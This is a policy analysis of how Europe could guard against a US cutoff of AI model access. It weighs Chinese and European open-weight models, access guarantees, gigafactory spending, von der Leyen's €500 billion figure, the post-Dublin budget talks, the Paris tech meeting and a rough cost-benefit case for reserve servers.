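The supply of new models could also end, because Moonshot can stop publishing them and the Chinese government could tell it to. Alibaba already withholds the weights of its largest Qwen models, the Max series. If new models stopped coming, a firm that relied on them would soon be using outdated AI, though it would have time to look for an alternative.

There is also a political objection to using Chinese models. Reiners points out that the EU now treats China as a "systemic rival" and has only recently caught up with the United States in recognising the security risks of Chinese technology. French and German leaders want a trade tool that would let them close entire markets to Chinese goods. A European hospital could adopt a Chinese model to protect itself from a US cutoff and then find that the EU disapproved.

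Non-Chinese open-weight models, such as Mistral's and Nvidia's Nemotron, avoid most of these objections. It seems reasonable to accept a somewhat weaker model with fewer worries about its origin as a fallback that a firm may use for a few weeks in ten years. The choice is harder for a firm that wants an open-weight model for daily work.

### A guarantee that would have worked in June

An American guarantee of access would cost the insurer nothing and let it keep the best model. But Chavez's version makes exceptions for security breaches and emergencies, so it probably would not have helped in June. Lutnick could have cited one and sent the same letter without formally breaking the promise.

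A useful guarantee would therefore have to limit the security exception. It could require the US government to show its evidence to European officials within days, or to exempt citizens of allied countries unless it had evidence against a particular user. A notice period would help even if the cutoff went ahead. If the insurer needs three weeks to switch models, 30 days' notice would prevent nearly all the damage.

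Washington would also need to have something to lose by breaking its word. Reiners notes that Washington needs European support to break China's hold on critical minerals, which gives the EU some bargaining power. The EU could also try to make its purchases of American AI chips conditional on continued access to models. Reiners thinks Washington wants its allies to be loyal to American technology while it reserves the right to use its dominance when convenient. If so, it will be reluctant to sign a binding agreement.

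A stronger arrangement would place a copy of the model with a European custodian, which could run it for existing customers if the developer stopped serving them. Sending the weights abroad is an export, so Commerce would have to license the copy in advance and agree not to withdraw the licence. The developer would have to trust the custodian with its most valuable property. Commerce and the developer seem unlikely to agree to this for the newest models, but they might for models that are a year old.

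### Seven gigafactories for €30 billion

The EU is spending its own money mainly on computing capacity. Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026) reported that the Commission opened its call for gigafactory proposals in July. The programme seeks up to €30 billion in total investment, much of it private, for the seven sites, or about €4.3 billion each.

If each site still has roughly 100,000 advanced processors, as von der Leyen said in 2025, €4.3 billion comes to about €43,000 per processor. A top Nvidia chip alone costs about €30,000 or more. The rest would have to cover the building, cooling, networks and power connection, so the sites may end up smaller or more expensive than planned.

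American companies invest far more. Amazon, Microsoft and Google's parent company, Alphabet, together spent more than $300 billion in 2025, mostly on data centres and the machines inside them. At that rate, they spend as much as the whole gigafactory programme about every six weeks. Europe does not need to match that spending to keep its hospitals and insurers running.

By the day of the Dublin meeting, the budget dispute and other funding problems had delayed the plan for months, according to Stanciuc. The programme continues, since companies can still bid while governments argue about who pays.

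A finished gigafactory would help the insurer on that Monday morning only if it already had a suitable model running and some processors free. Gigafactories are mainly meant for training, which over several years could give Europe better models of its own to fall back on, but the processors would still come from an American designer. Governments could make the sites more useful in a cutoff by requiring each one to reserve some capacity for essential services. The announced plans do not appear to include such a rule.

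Such a reserve would be fairly cheap. €1 billion would buy 2,000 eight-processor servers at €500,000 each, not counting buildings and electricity. If each server could answer a hundred requests at once, the reserve could handle 200,000 at a time. That is too few for the whole European economy, but it might keep AI services running in hospitals, emergency services and ministries while everyone else found a replacement.

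### Von der Leyen's €500 billion

Reports disagree about what the €500 billion that von der Leyen mentioned in Dublin would buy. Xinhua links it to Europe's broader technological sovereignty. Trend's *EU braucht 500 Milliarden Euro für KI-Wettbewerb* (2026), an Austrian agency report, says it is for needs such as more computing power and Europe's own top models. EconoTimes' *Von der Leyen Cites at Least €500 Billion Computing Investment Need* (2026) says it is needed for computing capacity alone, and stresses that it is a stated need, not a funding goal the EU has adopted. None of the three says over what period Europe would spend it.

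Spending €500 billion on computing alone would be an enormous expansion. The wider reading, in which the money also covers chips, cloud services, software and AI, is more plausible because the total would then be not far above the €422 billion in the Commission's June package. Von der Leyen said the money would come from both private investors and the EU's next long-term budget.

The largest part of the EU's contribution would probably come from the European Competitiveness Fund, which from 2028 would merge many existing EU industry and technology programmes. The Commission proposed about €409 billion for it in 2025, including the research programme Horizon Europe. But the fund would also have to pay for defence, space, clean energy and health, so AI would receive only a part.

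Public money might be necessary because, according to the leaders' steering note for Dublin, European investors have not matched some of the large, risky investments that AI requires, and foreign investors often make them instead (EconoTimes, *EU Leaders Put Investment and AI Value Chains at Center*, 2026). Foreign ownership can also bring back the problem that a European company was supposed to solve, since Washington could put pressure on an American firm that bought Mistral.

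### What followed Dublin

#### A fund for European technology companies

On 25 November, twelve days after the Dublin meeting, the Commission proposed a €50 billion Sovereign Tech Equity Fund to buy direct stakes in European companies working on AI, quantum computing and other critical technologies. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU proposes €50bn Sovereign Tech Equity Fund for AI and quantum* that the fund is meant to reduce dependence on American and Chinese technology. Virkkunen told reporters that no company should have to leave Europe for lack of finance. Europe attracts only about 5% of the world's venture capital.

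The fund would make larger investments than existing EU schemes do. One existing scheme invests up to €30 million in a company and another up to €300 million, according to *European Commission Proposes a €50 Billion Sovereign Tech Equity Fund* (2026), an article on the investment site HedgeCo. Developing a leading AI model can cost far more than €300 million. The insurer would benefit mainly indirectly, because a European developer with enough European money is less likely to sell itself to an American company.

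The Commission has prepared a legal basis for the fund in its proposed Quantum Act, but HedgeCo's article says the fund's size depends on the next EU budget. Virkkunen called €50 billion a "starting point".

#### No agreement on the budget

Costa presented his own compromise on the 2028 to 2034 budget on 21 November, according to the European Council's *Multiannual Financial Framework* (2026). He then invited the leaders to meet in Brussels on 26 and 27 November to discuss the budget and Ukraine's financing needs for 2027 (Costa, *Special European Council of 26-27 November 2026*, 2026).

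EU leaders did not agree on the seven-year budget, according to Euronews' *Sommet extraordinaire de l’UE sur le budget septennal se termine sans accord* (2026). Euronews' *What now for the EU budget after a chaotic, inconclusive summit?* (2026) reported the next day that the outcome left serious doubt about whether they could reach a deal by the end of the year. The new budget does not start until January 2028, so a delay of some months would not by itself cancel the AI programmes. But it makes planning difficult for companies that must decide whether to put billions into a data centre before they know how much the EU will add.

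The failure is also evidence of the leaders' priorities. They had agreed in Dublin that AI needed more money, but two weeks later none of them could or would make enough concessions elsewhere to settle the budget that was supposed to provide it. Their fear of another cutoff, even if sincere, had not made the usual budget dispute easier to resolve.

#### A blueprint for computing capacity

On 30 November the Commission received a "blueprint" for closing the AI gap with the United States and China, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU launches €500bn AI push as Dublin defends US tech* (2026). EUbusiness' *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth, says EU's AI envoy* (2026) reported that the blueprint proposes raising Europe's share of the world's computing capacity to 15% by 2030. The target measures capacity located in Europe, so an American cloud company could help to meet it by building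 data centres in Spain or Ireland. Those data centres would create European jobs but leave the insurer as exposed to an American order as before.

#### The Paris meeting

Macron and Jetten held their meeting of technology leaders at the Élysée Palace in Paris on 2 December. The eight companies that took part were Airbus, ASML, BMW, Ericsson, Mistral, Nokia, SAP and Siemens. The Élysée's *Sommet des Tech Creators* (2026) describes the aim as scaling up European technology through specific projects.

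Von der Leyen spoke more directly there than Costa had in Dublin. She said that both the United States and China had limited access to advanced technologies in the past year, and that Europe should therefore invest where the risks of dependency are greatest. Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*, which quotes her, does not specify which restrictions she meant. On the American side, she could well have meant the June cutoff, though chip controls would also fit. Her remark is better evidence than anything from Dublin that American restrictions were part of the argument for sovereignty by the end of the year.

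Most of the projects do not follow her principle closely. Mistral and ASML plan to build European computing capacity for advanced AI models, which could give a firm like the Ghent insurer somewhere to run a fallback. BMW, Siemens, Airbus and ASML will set up centres to design chips for cars, aircraft and robots, but those chips would not replace Nvidia's processors in data centres. Airbus and Mistral will use AI to work on a low-emission aircraft, and BMW, Mistral and Siemens will develop models for designing and testing vehicles. These may be good industrial projects, but they do little about cloud services and business software, where Europe is most exposed to a cutoff.

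The French presidency, one of the hosts, said the eight companies' projects could add as much as €150 billion a year to Europe's GDP by 2030 to 2035, but those projects have barely begun. Another 80 companies presented about 30 projects worth a little over €3 billion, or roughly €100 million per project.

#### A European research lab

At the meeting, seven countries also launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a non-profit research lab. Its private founders have committed €800 million over five years, according to the Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), and the participating countries plan to provide 100 million hours of processor time a year. That equals about 11,400 processors running all year, roughly a ninth of the number planned for one gigafactory.

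Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that the lab should start work in the second quarter of 2027 and is meant to reduce reliance on American and Chinese providers. The official announcement puts more weight on long-term research, under the heading "Beyond Large Language Models", and on keeping scientists in Europe. The hope is that companies can later build on the results, which would take years to reach the insurer. One of the founding partners, AMD, is itself an American chip company. Its involvement may still be sensible, since it gives Europe a second source of processors if Nvidia cannot deliver, but it would not help if the US government restricted both companies.

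### Is the money well spent?

Helberg argued in June that countries waste money when they copy technology they could buy from allies. The EU's record gives critics another reason to doubt its plans. Gupta argues in *Why the EU's €50bn bet on AI and quantum* (2026) that Brussels meets its targets when it buys something itself or guarantees a market for it, and misses them when it relies on private investors. The gigafactories, the equity fund and most of the €500 billion rely on private investors.

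Delays would add to the risk because AI processors lose much of their value within about five years as better ones appear. A gigafactory that opened three years late with the chips it first planned for would already be partly obsolete. The money for data centres could instead help European firms adopt AI sooner, which some economists think would do more for growth.

By a rough calculation, the larger sums are hard to justify as protection against a cutoff alone. Suppose that a very wide cutoff would cost 1% of the EU's yearly GDP, about €176 billion, and that spending €500 billion over ten years would prevent all of the damage. Spending that €50 billion a year makes sense as insurance only if the chance of such a cutoff is above 28% in any given year. Few people who fear a kill switch would put the chance nearly that high. The €1 billion reserve of servers would cost €200 million a year if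 the machines lasted five years. If the reserve prevented a tenth of the same damage, the hardware would be worth its cost if the chance of a cutoff were just over 1% a year.

Supporters of the larger programme can reply that its benefits go beyond protection against a cutoff. Data centres and AI companies bring income, skilled jobs and tax revenue, and private investors would carry much of the financial risk. Europe would also be in a stronger negotiating position. If American officials knew that European firms could switch to something nearly as good, they would have less to gain from threatening those firms and more reason to offer the guarantee that Viola could not get.

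They can also argue that waiting is dangerous. A company can download an open-weight model in an afternoon, but Europe cannot train engineers or build a data centre during a crisis, and Chinese developers might stop publishing their best work. By 2030, a cutoff could stop a factory rather than just be a nuisance, as it was in June 2026, because firms are handing more tasks to AI agents.

These arguments are good reasons for some public investment in European AI, but they depend on the projects succeeding as businesses. Europe can reduce the damage from another cutoff like June's without waiting for them to succeed. Public bodies could require a tested second model in their contracts, and governments could pay European data centres to keep servers ready for essential services. This would use the method Gupta thinks works best for the EU, with governments buying a service themselves instead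 of hoping investors will provide it.
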